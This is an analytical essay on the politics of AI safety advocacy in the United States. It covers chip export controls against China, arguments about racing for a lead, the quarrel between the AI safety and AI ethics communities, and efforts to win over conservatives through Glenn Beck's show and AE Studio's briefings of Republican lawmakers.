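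The policy also departed from Flynn's advice by restricting chips and equipment together, and by taking effect before Japan and the Netherlands agreed, in January 2023, to restrict their own equipment makers. It seems that funders and researchers worried about catastrophe helped build the institutions that designed the controls, and that many others supported the controls with no interest in catastrophic risk.

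Both parties in Congress supported the export controls on China, and Republicans wanted stricter ones. In 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review that accused the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of the controls, of putting companies' interests before national security. The parties' agreement on restricting China encouraged advocates, but it did not show that either party would accept rules for American laboratories.

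### A lead as time for safety

Two widely read essays of 2024 tied the rivalry with China more closely to the AI laboratories' own work. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to realize this and join the race. According to Transformer, he wanted America to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy to stay ahead.

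Aschenbrenner thought that a wide lead over China, protected by much better security at the laboratories, would give developers time to be cautious. They would need to pause at dangerous points to check whether they could control their systems. A country two years ahead could take some months to do this and still be first, while a country two weeks ahead would feel it had to press on.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called his version the "entente strategy" in "Machines of Loving Grace", and credited it to a draft from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. A group of democracies would develop AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. They would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for moving towards democracy, and back the offer with military superiority over those that refused. Such a coalition would be able to slow down and gain time for safety, but this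 was at most a by-product of the strategy, whose stated goal was for democracies to prevail.

Both versions assume that whoever holds the lead will use it to work on safety. Aschenbrenner partly justified this assumption, since he expected the government to take over the most advanced work and could imagine it deciding to wait. Without a national project, that decision is left to companies that also compete with one another. An American laboratory two years ahead of any Chinese one may be only two months ahead of a rival in San Francisco, which the export controls do not slow down.

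China could also respond before the lead had provided much extra time. The Cairo Review essay points out that neither government would know exactly how close the other was to AGI, and that fear of coming second could tempt either to attack the other's data centres. Beijing might even move against Taiwan, where American companies have their best chips made. The essay also quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

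Soon after publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner founded a hedge fund, now reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. This gave him a financial stake in the build-out he recommended, which is a reason to examine his claim of urgency carefully, though it does not make his argument wrong.

### An AI that America cannot control

In November 2024, after months of pitching to Republican lawmakers, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, made a different argument in *Making a conservative case for alignment*. It assumed that Trump would want America to build AGI first, but argued that being first would be worth little if the system did not stay under American control. It wrote that an unaligned AGI "would threaten American sovereignty just as much as a Chinese-built one", so winning had to include solving alignment.

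This argument centred on loss of control, which most advocates of national-security framing had given lower priority. It also presented the danger as a threat to sovereignty, which conservatives already valued. Legislators could therefore object to AI that the American government could not control, even if they did not care about humanity in the abstract.

AE Studio made the argument easier to accept by asking for no restrictions. It said a conservative approach need not slow progress or limit open-source models, and proposed a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The company acknowledged that such a programme would fund the kind of work it did.

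The weak point of this argument is the "alignment tax", the time or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe. AE Studio hoped the tax would be negative, meaning that safer systems would also work better, but it conceded that the incoming administration would not tolerate a large positive one. The argument therefore fails if the tax is large, which is when the country would need the argument most.

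Taken literally, though, AE Studio's comparison implies more than the post states. If an uncontrolled AI and a Chinese victory are equally bad, America should accept a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing to China in exchange for any larger fall in the chance of losing control. A safety measure that slowed American companies could easily pass that test. Someone who believed the slogan would have to weigh the two risks, and could not reject the measure just because it caused delay.

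### What safety rules would cost

In 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that America faced little trade-off between AI safety and competing with China. He divided the race into three levels: compute (the chips in data centres), the models companies train on them, and the applications people build with the models. He estimated that America had ten times China's compute, which he equated to a lead of one to two years. Models depend mainly on compute, so America led there too. China's best chance was in applications, such as robots, drones and factories, where it could make better use of slightly worse models.

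Alexander then estimated the cost of the safety laws under discussion, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the work itself, which is about 0.03% to 0.1% of the $25 billion to $75 billion he gave as the cost of training a model such as GPT-6.

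People at AI laboratories told Alexander that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1 per cent of training costs. He added another 1 per cent for the outside audits and chip location checks he expected advocates to seek next. The combined 2 per cent would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8.

His arithmetic is sound, and his conclusion would hold even if his estimates were far off. He considered that the true cost might be 10 per cent, and that there might be ten such burdens. The third and fourth rows below show those cases, assuming that America's budget stays the same. The last row shows the effect of selling advanced chips directly to China, a figure he took from the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

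| Assumption | American computing advantage |
|---|---|
| No safety rules | 10 times |
| Rules add 2 per cent to training costs | 9.8 times |
| Rules add 10 per cent | 9.1 times |
| Ten rules each add 10 per cent | 5 times |
| Direct sales of advanced chips to China | about 2 times |

The last row counts only the compute that each country would add in 2026, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Even so, chip sales matter far more than disclosure laws.

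This calculation works less well for delays. If a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years, a 2 per cent rise in cost shortens that lead by only three to six days. But a rule that made a company wait would reduce its lead directly. The 90-day review in the senators' Preserving American Dominance in AI Act equals an eighth to a quarter of the lead that Alexander estimated. The real loss would be smaller, because a company could train its next model while it waited. Alexander's cost estimates were for the modest bills of 2025, so they do not apply to the licences that senators proposed in 2024, and even less to Gladstone AI's limit on training. On a full pause, he replied that most of its supporters want one that binds China as well.

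Alexander also doubted that safety rules would, on balance, slow America. He argued that rules protecting model weights from theft keep out Chinese spies, that location checks on chips would expose smugglers, and that modest rules now could prevent a panicked overreaction after an accident. He was much more critical of Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess whether their AI systems discriminate. He regarded it as an AI ethics law that would hold back AI applications, the area where he thought China was most likely to win. He therefore defended safety regulation partly by criticising the kind of regulation associated with the AI ethics community.

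### If China is not racing

Alexander assumed there was a race, but Transformer and others dispute that China is racing towards AGI. The argument for widening America's lead to buy time depends most on whether China is racing. If no rival is close behind, America can stop to test its systems whenever it likes, and hurrying to widen the lead adds danger for no gain. Aschenbrenner could reply that he had predicted a future Chinese effort, which evidence about present policy cannot rule out.

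Part of the case for controlling chips still holds. Slowing a rival matters less if the rival has a different goal, but it still helps if fewer organisations can build dangerous systems. Better security also helps, because criminals and other governments steal too, and a country content to follow has good reason to copy a finished model.

If there were no race with China, nobody could object that rules would lose it. Alexander's argument would then have no objection to answer, though the rules would be just as cheap. AE Studio's argument would hardly change. A system beyond anyone's control would threaten Americans even if China had no AI industry, and the comparison with a Chinese system only helps them judge how worried to be. The arguments that depend least on a race also rely least on China, so an advocate who wanted to avoid the dispute over whether there is a race would have to give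 up much of the frame's appeal.

### Export controls after 2022

Biden's officials kept tightening the controls as companies and Chinese manufacturers found ways around them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800, and the Commerce Department banned their sale there in October 2023. As CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes, Huawei had released a phone a month earlier with a more advanced processor than the controls were meant to allow, which the Chinese company SMIC had made with older equipment. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide.

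Trump's second administration used the controls differently. It banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and announced in May that it would drop the Diffusion Rule. In August it allowed H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. According to The Wire China, it also imposed controls on chip-design software and then lifted them in exchange for rare earth minerals. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, told the magazine that the military justification for chip controls was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves", and that their real purpose was economic competition. Khan, who had helped design the original policy, said that selling China unlimited numbers of a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip would amount to cancelling that policy.

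The disagreement was only partly partisan. Trump's own AI plan called for stricter controls on components for chipmaking equipment, and many of the officials and analysts who objected to the H20 sales were conservatives. They shared the goal of beating China with David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, but disagreed with him about how to do it. Sacks wanted the world to depend on American technology, while the objectors wanted to deny China as much of it as possible.

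In 2026 the administration moved back towards restriction. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips, although officials disputed a claim that the subsidiaries had been able to buy them without licences. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that sells large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals the computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*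 (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

To justify the rule, the bureau warns, much as advocates of national-security framing had, that foreign governments could use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction and mount cyberattacks. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note, says the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and had asked Congress for a new law to cover it. The bureau's announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale took as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing it. Trump, meanwhile, defended sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad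 thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the repeal removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, the part of an AI system that safety advocates had most wanted to keep from anyone who might misuse it.

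## Keeping a distance from AI ethics groups

Besides talking about weapons and China, safety advocates had to decide how to treat the AI ethics community, which had warned about present harms for years. The ethics community looked like a natural ally because it wanted rules for the same companies that the safety community feared, but many conservatives regarded its work on race and gender as left-wing politics. By the spring of 2023, the two communities were quarrelling in public anyway.

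### The quarrel after the pause letter

The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a critique of large language models by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Three days after the letter appeared, all four responded in a statement from Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real media, and they agreed that unelected technology executives should not decide such matters. But they thought the letter drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing and toward imaginary "powerful digital minds". They said it ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

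The four blamed longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today. They wanted regulation to force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold companies responsible for what the models produced. Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Safety researchers felt that ethics researchers were dismissing them too. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) listed complaints from both communities. Safety researchers said ethicists had ruled out uncontrollable AI without a sound argument and had called the worry fearmongering, a fetish or a kind of religion. They likened working only on biased algorithms to rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic, and they resented the charge that their concerns grew out of eugenics. Ethics researchers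 complained that the safety community ignored their expertise, attracted more money and gloated about its press coverage.

Much of this comes down to one factual disagreement, which more politeness would not have resolved. Safety researchers generally think that people will eventually build AI systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Someone who holds the second view will naturally see extinction warnings as advertising for AI companies, since the warnings make their products sound powerful.

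The journal *Nature* sided with the ethicists in a June 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic paper that disputes the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". In July, Bender rejected the idea of a "schism" between safety and ethics, calling it ahistorical in a post that OODA Loop partly reprinted. Some prospective allies therefore did not want the alliance that others hoped for.

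### Whether extinction warnings distracted anyone

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge that extinction talk is a distraction into two causal steps. The talk must produce some effect, such as more hype and investment in AI, and that effect must then keep people from dealing with present harm. The paper doubts both steps. ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the fear, because it attracted money and made people worry about what would come next. The paper accepts, however, that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could be a distraction.

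Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk draws public concern away from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

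The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. One result from the second experiment supported the ethicists, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

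Safety advocates welcomed the study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concluded from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far. The experiments show that reading a few headlines does not make people care less about bias. Many ethicists were worried about how a Senate committee divides its hearings or a foundation divides its grants, which the experiments did not test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

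There is less evidence about institutions, and it is mixed. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and DAIR $1.1 million over two, more per year than its previous grants to either. In November ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million for work on present harms. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that month were about catastrophic dangers, and one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other bodies were better placed to handle present harms. Since grants take months to arrange, and nobody knows what funders would otherwise have done, this evidence rules out only a sudden collapse in support for ethics work.

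If public attention is not limited to a fixed amount, catastrophic risk advocates and AI ethics groups would have lost little of it by associating with each other. The case for keeping their distance has to rest on party politics.

### How "AI safety" came to sound left-wing

The political argument for keeping a distance was that ethics groups appealed mainly to Democrats and would put off Republicans, making a law harder to pass. Much ethics research measures how software treats people of different races and sexes, and asks companies or governments to correct unfair results. Many conservatives distrust such corrections, and when companies applied them to chatbots, critics on the right called the products "woke AI". Few legislators, and fewer voters, know the field well enough to tell ethics groups from those concerned with catastrophic risk. They would judge a joint campaign by whichever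 demand they recognised, which for a Republican would probably be the one about bias. With 51 seats in the Senate, Democrats needed at least nine Republicans to end debate on a bill.

Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, published in June 2024, shows how easily people could confuse work on catastrophic risk with AI ethics. Researchers who feared that an advanced AI would develop hostile aims of its own had begun using the phrase "AI safety" about a decade earlier. As police forces, lenders and employers adopted AI, ethics specialists warned about bias. ChatGPT then raised another problem, since a chatbot trained on the internet could repeat the lies and insults found there. Retraining the models on reliable material would have been slow and expensive, so companies added "guardrails", patches meant to reduce false, biased or hateful output. By 2024 "AI safety" could refer to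 any of this work.

The guardrails sometimes went too far. Axios gives the example of an image generator that, after a company adjusts it to show professionals who are not all white, draws America's founding fathers as Black. Many on the right saw such results as proof that the companies had built their politics into the software. Elon Musk led an effort to redefine safe AI as AI without these limits on its speech. AI "should not be taught to lie", he said that May, even when the truth was politically incorrect.

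Musk had also signed the pause letter, and his foundation was a major donor to the institute that published it. His case suggests that a person could fear superhuman AI and also despise "woke" chatbots, as advocates of keeping a distance from AI ethics groups were counting on. Axios reports what prominent people meant by the phrase, but not how many Republican voters agreed with them.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that keeping away from ethics groups would protect the safety community's reputation. Companies had installed the guardrails that conservatives encountered whenever a chatbot refused a request, and safety advocates could not change that by declining invitations from DAIR. Senator Cruz's attack on "woke" safety standards also did not depend on which groups had signed each other's letters. The argument also leaves out the Democrats who might lose interest in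 a bill that ignored discrimination.

Critics lumped the communities together in other ways too. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a safety researcher, describes ethicists who equate safety people with accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, and accelerationists who equate safety people with ethicists. The author jokes that safety people want to be friends with both.

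### Disavowal, neutrality or silence

An advocate who accepted the political argument could act on it by attacking ethics groups, keeping a distance from them, or just staying quiet about causes unrelated to AI. These options have very different drawbacks.

Open disavowal sends the clearest signal. It means telling conservatives that bias research is a distraction or a partisan project, and that AI safety has nothing to do with it. Bristow and colleagues report that people on the safety side had dismissed ethics concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues", but they withheld the source to protect individuals, so it is hard to tell how common this was. Scott Alexander's criticism of Colorado's AI Act was a milder example, because he attacked the policy and not the people behind it. But disavowal confirms what ethicists already believed about the safety community, gives reporters a feud to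 write about, and gives Democrats who care about civil rights a reason to stay away.

The clearest call for neutrality toward AI ethics groups came after the Paris AI summit of early 2025, from a member of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and to which many safety advocates belong. The writer thought association with AI ethics was one of the most likely ways for AI safety to become partisan in the near term, and advised advocates to avoid acting as part of the same movement, but also to avoid seeming to oppose it or compete with it for attention. The writer also suggested joint statements by experts from both parties and early briefings for journalists of different political leanings, so that no group would be seen as owning the cause. The writer admitted to having no expertise in politicisation.

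In practice, neutrality is hard to maintain. For example, an ethics group and a safety group might both want independent audits of AI models, and the ethics group might ask the safety group to sign a joint letter to Congress. If the safety group signs, the two could look like one movement, but it could seem hostile if it refuses. The advice does not cover this choice.

A LessWrong post of July 2026 argued that AI safety advocates should stay silent on unrelated causes. It compared the movement to an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting Earth, warns Congress, and then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. Listeners would begin to doubt her warning. The author accepted that AI safety was bound to be political, since it asks governments to license companies and sign treaties, but said that every opinion on immigration, the Middle East or feminism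 reduced the movement's credibility with people who disagreed and gained it nothing. The post drew on the climate movement's habit of taking up other causes.

An advocate could follow this last rule and still work closely with ethics groups on audits or liability, as long as the campaign kept to AI. Advocates would have to give up some arguments they enjoyed, but not their allies. Some people who replied to the post were unconvinced because they thought the world's inability to coordinate was behind both AI risk and many of those other problems.

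Since both pieces of advice date from after 2024, they cannot show what advocates intended when they first had Congress's attention. Organisations' publications from that period look closer to neutrality than to disavowal. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction did not mention bias. But about a week later, in June 2023, the centre published a document on existing policy proposals aimed at both present and future harms. Bristow and colleagues cite that document as evidence of common ground.

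### The same companies and many of the same rules

Some people in the safety community opposed this distance. Soon after GPT-4 was released, one member argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI safety and AI ethics groups faced the same problem, which was that a few companies could build and release what they liked without anyone's consent. This was true whether the resulting AI discriminated against job applicants or killed everyone. The member thought it was dangerous to give AI systems important decisions if they were stupid, and dangerous to build them if they were close to superhuman. In either case, the member wanted to restrain the companies through competition law, liability for what their models produce, support for copyright lawsuits and limits on computing power.

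This coalition was to include people across the political spectrum, so it did not require giving up on Republicans. Hawley and Blumenthal already shared an anger at large technology companies. The author conceded that people in a broad alliance may stop saying what they think for fear of seeming strange to their partners, but thought that partners would also bring knowledge the safety community lacked.

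A more serious difficulty is that groups with a common opponent may still disagree about rules. Many safety advocates wanted licensing, for example, but Bristow and colleagues warn that talk of existential risk can benefit the largest firms by encouraging burdensome rules that shut out their competitors. Someone worried mainly about concentrated power may prefer no licence to one that only OpenAI and Google can afford.

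The overlap is clearer in smaller measures. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) argued that the feud between "doomers" and "ethicists" was holding AI governance back. CSET's summary of the article lists measures both could support: more expertise inside government, better measurement of AI systems, independent audits, disclosure, incident tracking, and liability. People can support all of these without deciding whether AI could cause human extinction. The access an auditor needs to inspect a model for bias would also help in testing it for dangerous abilities. Arnold and Toner also warned that technology companies and investors were preparing to oppose practical controls of every kind, and were playing down present harms as readily as future ones.

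*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had also linked the two sets of worries. It argued that the social and political damage done by existing systems could make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle, even if nobody ever built a runaway AI. On that view, someone who cared only about extinction would still have a reason to fund work on present harm. The paper proposed mechanisms but did not estimate how much they added to the risk, so funders could not use it to decide how much to spend.

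### How separate the two communities are

Bristow and colleagues also objected to distance because describing two opposing camps could help create them. They pointed to research on sorting, in which people's opinions bundle into opposed groups. Once this happens, people stereotype the other side more easily and hear less from "surprising validators", people who agree with an opponent on some point and say so. In 2024, opinions on AI were still only loosely sorted. Some people on both the left and the right took uncontrollable AI seriously, and some on both sides did not. An advocate who treated ethics as belonging to the left would increase this sorting, and could bring about the partisan deadlock that distance was supposed to prevent.

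Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or security between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. A paper counted as purely safety or purely ethics if all its matches came from one list. The two groups were almost equal in size, and only 9.5 per cent of the papers used terms from both lists.

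The researchers then labelled authors by the papers they had written and looked at who worked with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Collaborations between authors of the same kind | 83.1 per cent |
| Safety authors' collaborations that were with other safety authors | 73.5 per cent |
| Ethics authors' collaborations that were with other ethics authors | 68.2 per cent |
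| Safety–ethics pairs linked by five or fewer steps of co-authorship | 16.9 per cent |
| The same, if labels were assigned at random | 21.5 per cent |

These figures probably exaggerate the divide. Each paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors will tend to have matching labels even if nobody avoids the other side. Also, 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors had mixed records. The first three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if the calculation covers only links among safety and ethics authors, which suggests that the calculation either left out this mixed majority or assigned each of them to a side.

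Roytburg and Miller also stress that the connections are fragile, since 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. So most of that concentration comes from a few prolific researchers who connect the whole network, as they would in many fields.

The study shows two research literatures with little shared vocabulary, but it does not show that the researchers dislike one another. It also covers academics, whereas the people deciding whether to keep their distance were mostly advocates in Washington.

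### What courting the right leaves out

Some people in the safety community thought the strategy courted the wrong side. In reply to the 2026 advice about silence, one participant argued that the left pays attention to harms that are already happening, and that it was perverse to hold this against the left while courting a right that sided with industry and the military. The critic thought that safety-minded people would have been slower to join the laboratories now racing one another if they had absorbed more of the left's suspicion of business. The critic also expected AI to kill people through dictatorship, after a few people had used it to gain enormous power, which would make the left's wariness of power directly relevant to extinction.

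Others replied that much of the left regarded AI as a scam, so an alliance would tie people who feared that AI would transform the world to people who believed it hardly worked. They added that Republicans would hold power in Washington until at least the 2028 election, and that anyone who expected dangerous AI before then could not wait for a friendlier government. This reply is persuasive about the need for Republican votes but less persuasive as a reason to avoid working on present harms, because action on several of them already had support in both parties. In 2023, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights.

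Advocates could therefore work on many present harms without losing Republican support, but keeping that support was much harder if they worked on racial and sexual discrimination. Gebru and others had built the field of AI ethics on that subject, so a safety community that kept its distance for the sake of Republican votes would be asking ethics researchers to set aside the issue they cared about most.

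## Recruiting conservative messengers

Avoiding ethics groups could at most remove one reason for conservatives to distrust the AI safety community. Some advocates also wanted to convince conservatives that AI posed a catastrophic risk, and thought the warning would have to come from another conservative.

Few people who hear that AI might kill everyone can check the claim, so they look at who is making it and what that person might want. A Republican legislator may suspect that a Berkeley researcher who votes for Democrats already wanted more federal regulation and is using a frightening argument to get it. A conservative who dislikes regulation attracts less suspicion because he is asking for something he usually opposes. He is also more likely to know which arguments other conservatives take seriously. Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, told Nicky Woolf for *How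 MAGA learned to love AI safety* that people look to politicians "for social proof, for signaling". They may look to a radio host or a pastor for the same reason.

The AI safety community had very few conservatives who could act as messengers. In 2024 the alignment research company AE Studio surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers, and more than 98 per cent identified as something other than conservative, according to *Making a conservative case for alignment*. That group included centrists and libertarians as well as people on the left, but a libertarian would not be an obvious choice to address a conservative church. Advocates who wanted a conservative voice would mostly have to find one outside the community.

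### The argument over Glenn Beck

In mid-2023 Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster with a large radio audience, seemed willing to speak to conservatives about AI risk. In about a month he had made two hour-long segments on AI, including an interview with Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. Beck had known the subject for years. He had once discussed the idea of a technological singularity on air and mentioned people at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Someone who followed AI safety proposed online that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and one of the most pessimistic commentators on AI, should go on the show.

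The proposer argued that no other popular news host took the danger as seriously as Beck. Beck neither joked about extinction nor played it down, and told his audience that AI would cure cancer just before it killed everybody. He had quoted Yudkowsky on air and seemed to support a pause by the United States alone, on national-security grounds. He also said that people such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had declined his invitations for political reasons. Many of Beck's listeners were retirees who voted and wrote to their member of Congress. The proposer disliked Yudkowsky personally but expected anyone else to weaken the message for fear of sounding crazy.

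Others thought the appearance would be a mistake. One objected that liberals, who run most American institutions, would take the cause less seriously. Another expected it to do real harm by making AI safety look like a conservative cause, so that the parties would take sides sooner and people would stop thinking clearly about it. Some suggested briefing Beck in private, or going on neutral programmes first. Since Beck was already covering the subject without help, one person wanted to save conservative shows for later, in case the issue began to drift left. Someone else joked that if Yudkowsky did Beck's show and Paul Christiano, a less pessimistic researcher, did Rachel Maddow's, the right would put the chance of AI killing everyone at 99 per cent and the left would put it at 20 per cent.

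Supporters of the idea replied that liberals do not watch conservative talk shows and would hardly notice, and that authors often appear on them to sell books. They also argued that speaking only on neutral programmes would itself help to split the issue along party lines, because AI safety was more likely to become a liberal cause in the long run. This forecast was fairly accurate, since by early 2025 many Republicans associated AI safety with the Biden administration.

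Nobody seems to have pointed out a flaw in the plan to hold conservative shows in reserve. By the time an issue has become associated with the left, conservative listeners have heard that it belongs to the other side, and hosts have less reason to invite anyone who works on it. In Heninger's account, environmental activists failed to seek Republican allies while Republicans were still open to them. That would be a reason to accept Beck's invitation early.

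In July 2025 someone asked the commenter who had feared a conservative label whether they still did, now that AI safety looked closer to a liberal or anti-Trump cause. The commenter replied that appearing on conservative media was now a great idea, that they had done it themselves, and that they had probably been wrong two years before. The commenter was probably Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project and had been Beck's guest that April, though other safety advocates also talked to conservative media that year.

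Kokotajlo told Beck that AI companies were in a "reckless race" to build systems better than humans at everything, according to *Permanent dystopia* (2025), an article from Beck's media company, The Blaze. He said that many people at these companies had known from the start that the technology could kill everyone. He had left OpenAI, giving up millions of dollars in equity, because he saw little effort to work out how to control AI smarter than its makers. He presented himself as a former insider who had made a sacrifice for his opinion, and did not claim to be a conservative. Beck's trust in him gave listeners one reason to trust him too, so a safety researcher may not need to share an audience's politics if the host does.

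Beck also gave the warning without guests. In July 2025 he described Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as "like an alien life form" to which people might look like ants. The Blaze (2025) reported his remarks, and the article was entered into the record of a House hearing on 16 July. A talk show can reach Congress quite directly, but advocates cannot control what a sympathetic host says. Beck also called Grok 4 "maybe one of the last steps to AGI", and the article repeated predictions that the model would uncover new laws of physics by 2027. If such claims prove wrong, listeners may discount the warning as well.

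Tristan Harris returned to The Glenn Beck Program in *Is AI now UNCONTROLLABLE?* to discuss a provision in Trump's budget bill that would have made AI regulation solely a federal matter. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, made a populist case on the show. He talked about playing with his two-year-old son that morning and asked why a few men in San Francisco should decide whether the boy would have to merge with a machine. Beck signed a petition about superintelligence, as did the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has a very different following.

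It remains unclear whether Yudkowsky should have gone on the show in 2023. The later guests appeared when Republicans controlled Washington and AI safety was already drifting towards the Democrats, so a conservative platform carried much less risk of making it look right-wing. Still, their appearances weaken the prediction that one conservative show would brand the whole cause as right-wing. The commenter's change of mind is only one person's opinion, though a considered one from someone who had tried it.

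### Briefing Republicans

AE Studio made the argument directly to Republican policymakers. In the months before the November 2024 election, it talked to representatives on the House's AI task force, senior congressional staff and researchers at influential think tanks.

AE Studio began by explaining that even developers are unsure what goes on inside their models, and that models improve in a regular pattern, known as scaling laws, as developers train them with more data and computing power. It reported that this explanation consistently produced "oh shit, this seems like a big deal" moments. It then made the problem feel urgent with examples of weak security at leading laboratories and Chinese theft of intellectual property. The company held back its policy proposals until listeners had absorbed the danger. By then, it wrote, they had started to suggest measures themselves, such as more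 money for the US AI Safety Institute and Pentagon preparations for AGI. When they asked how anyone could solve alignment, the company proposed its large research programme.

This order makes sense because a Republican who dislikes regulators may reject the danger along with the remedy if a visitor opens by asking for a new regulator. A legislator who has come up with the remedy himself has no such reason to resist. Appealing to things Republicans already valued, chiefly American leadership and security, probably helped too. AE Studio described preventing human extinction as conservative in the most basic sense, since it preserves what earlier generations built. It also recalled Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation strategist in the 1950s who insisted on analysing nuclear war when most people refused to think about it.

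The company warned others against "feigning allegiance". It advised them to build relationships around values they really shared, without pushing for quick commitments, and said the cause needed more genuine conservatives and fewer people who were "kinda pretending to be" conservative. It credited much of its progress to its credibility as a conservative-leaning voice. But by its own survey, hardly anyone reading the advice could follow that example. A progressive researcher could still introduce Republicans to a conservative colleague or talk to them openly as an outsider. Pretending was risky as well as dishonest because, as Leicht later pointed out, politicians can look up an expert's past statements.

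All of this evidence comes from AE Studio, which did not name the lawmakers, count the meetings or describe any that went badly. Politicians are often polite to visitors and can say that something sounds serious without committing to anything. AE Studio also stood to gain from the research programme it proposed, though it wrote that it had been reluctant to promote its own work until others advised it to be more direct. It added that it was new to policy and still learning. The strongest result it reported is that lawmakers offered ideas of their own, which goes beyond politeness. But the company was asking for research money, not restrictions, so its account is weak evidence of how the same lawmakers would have responded to a proposal for licensing.

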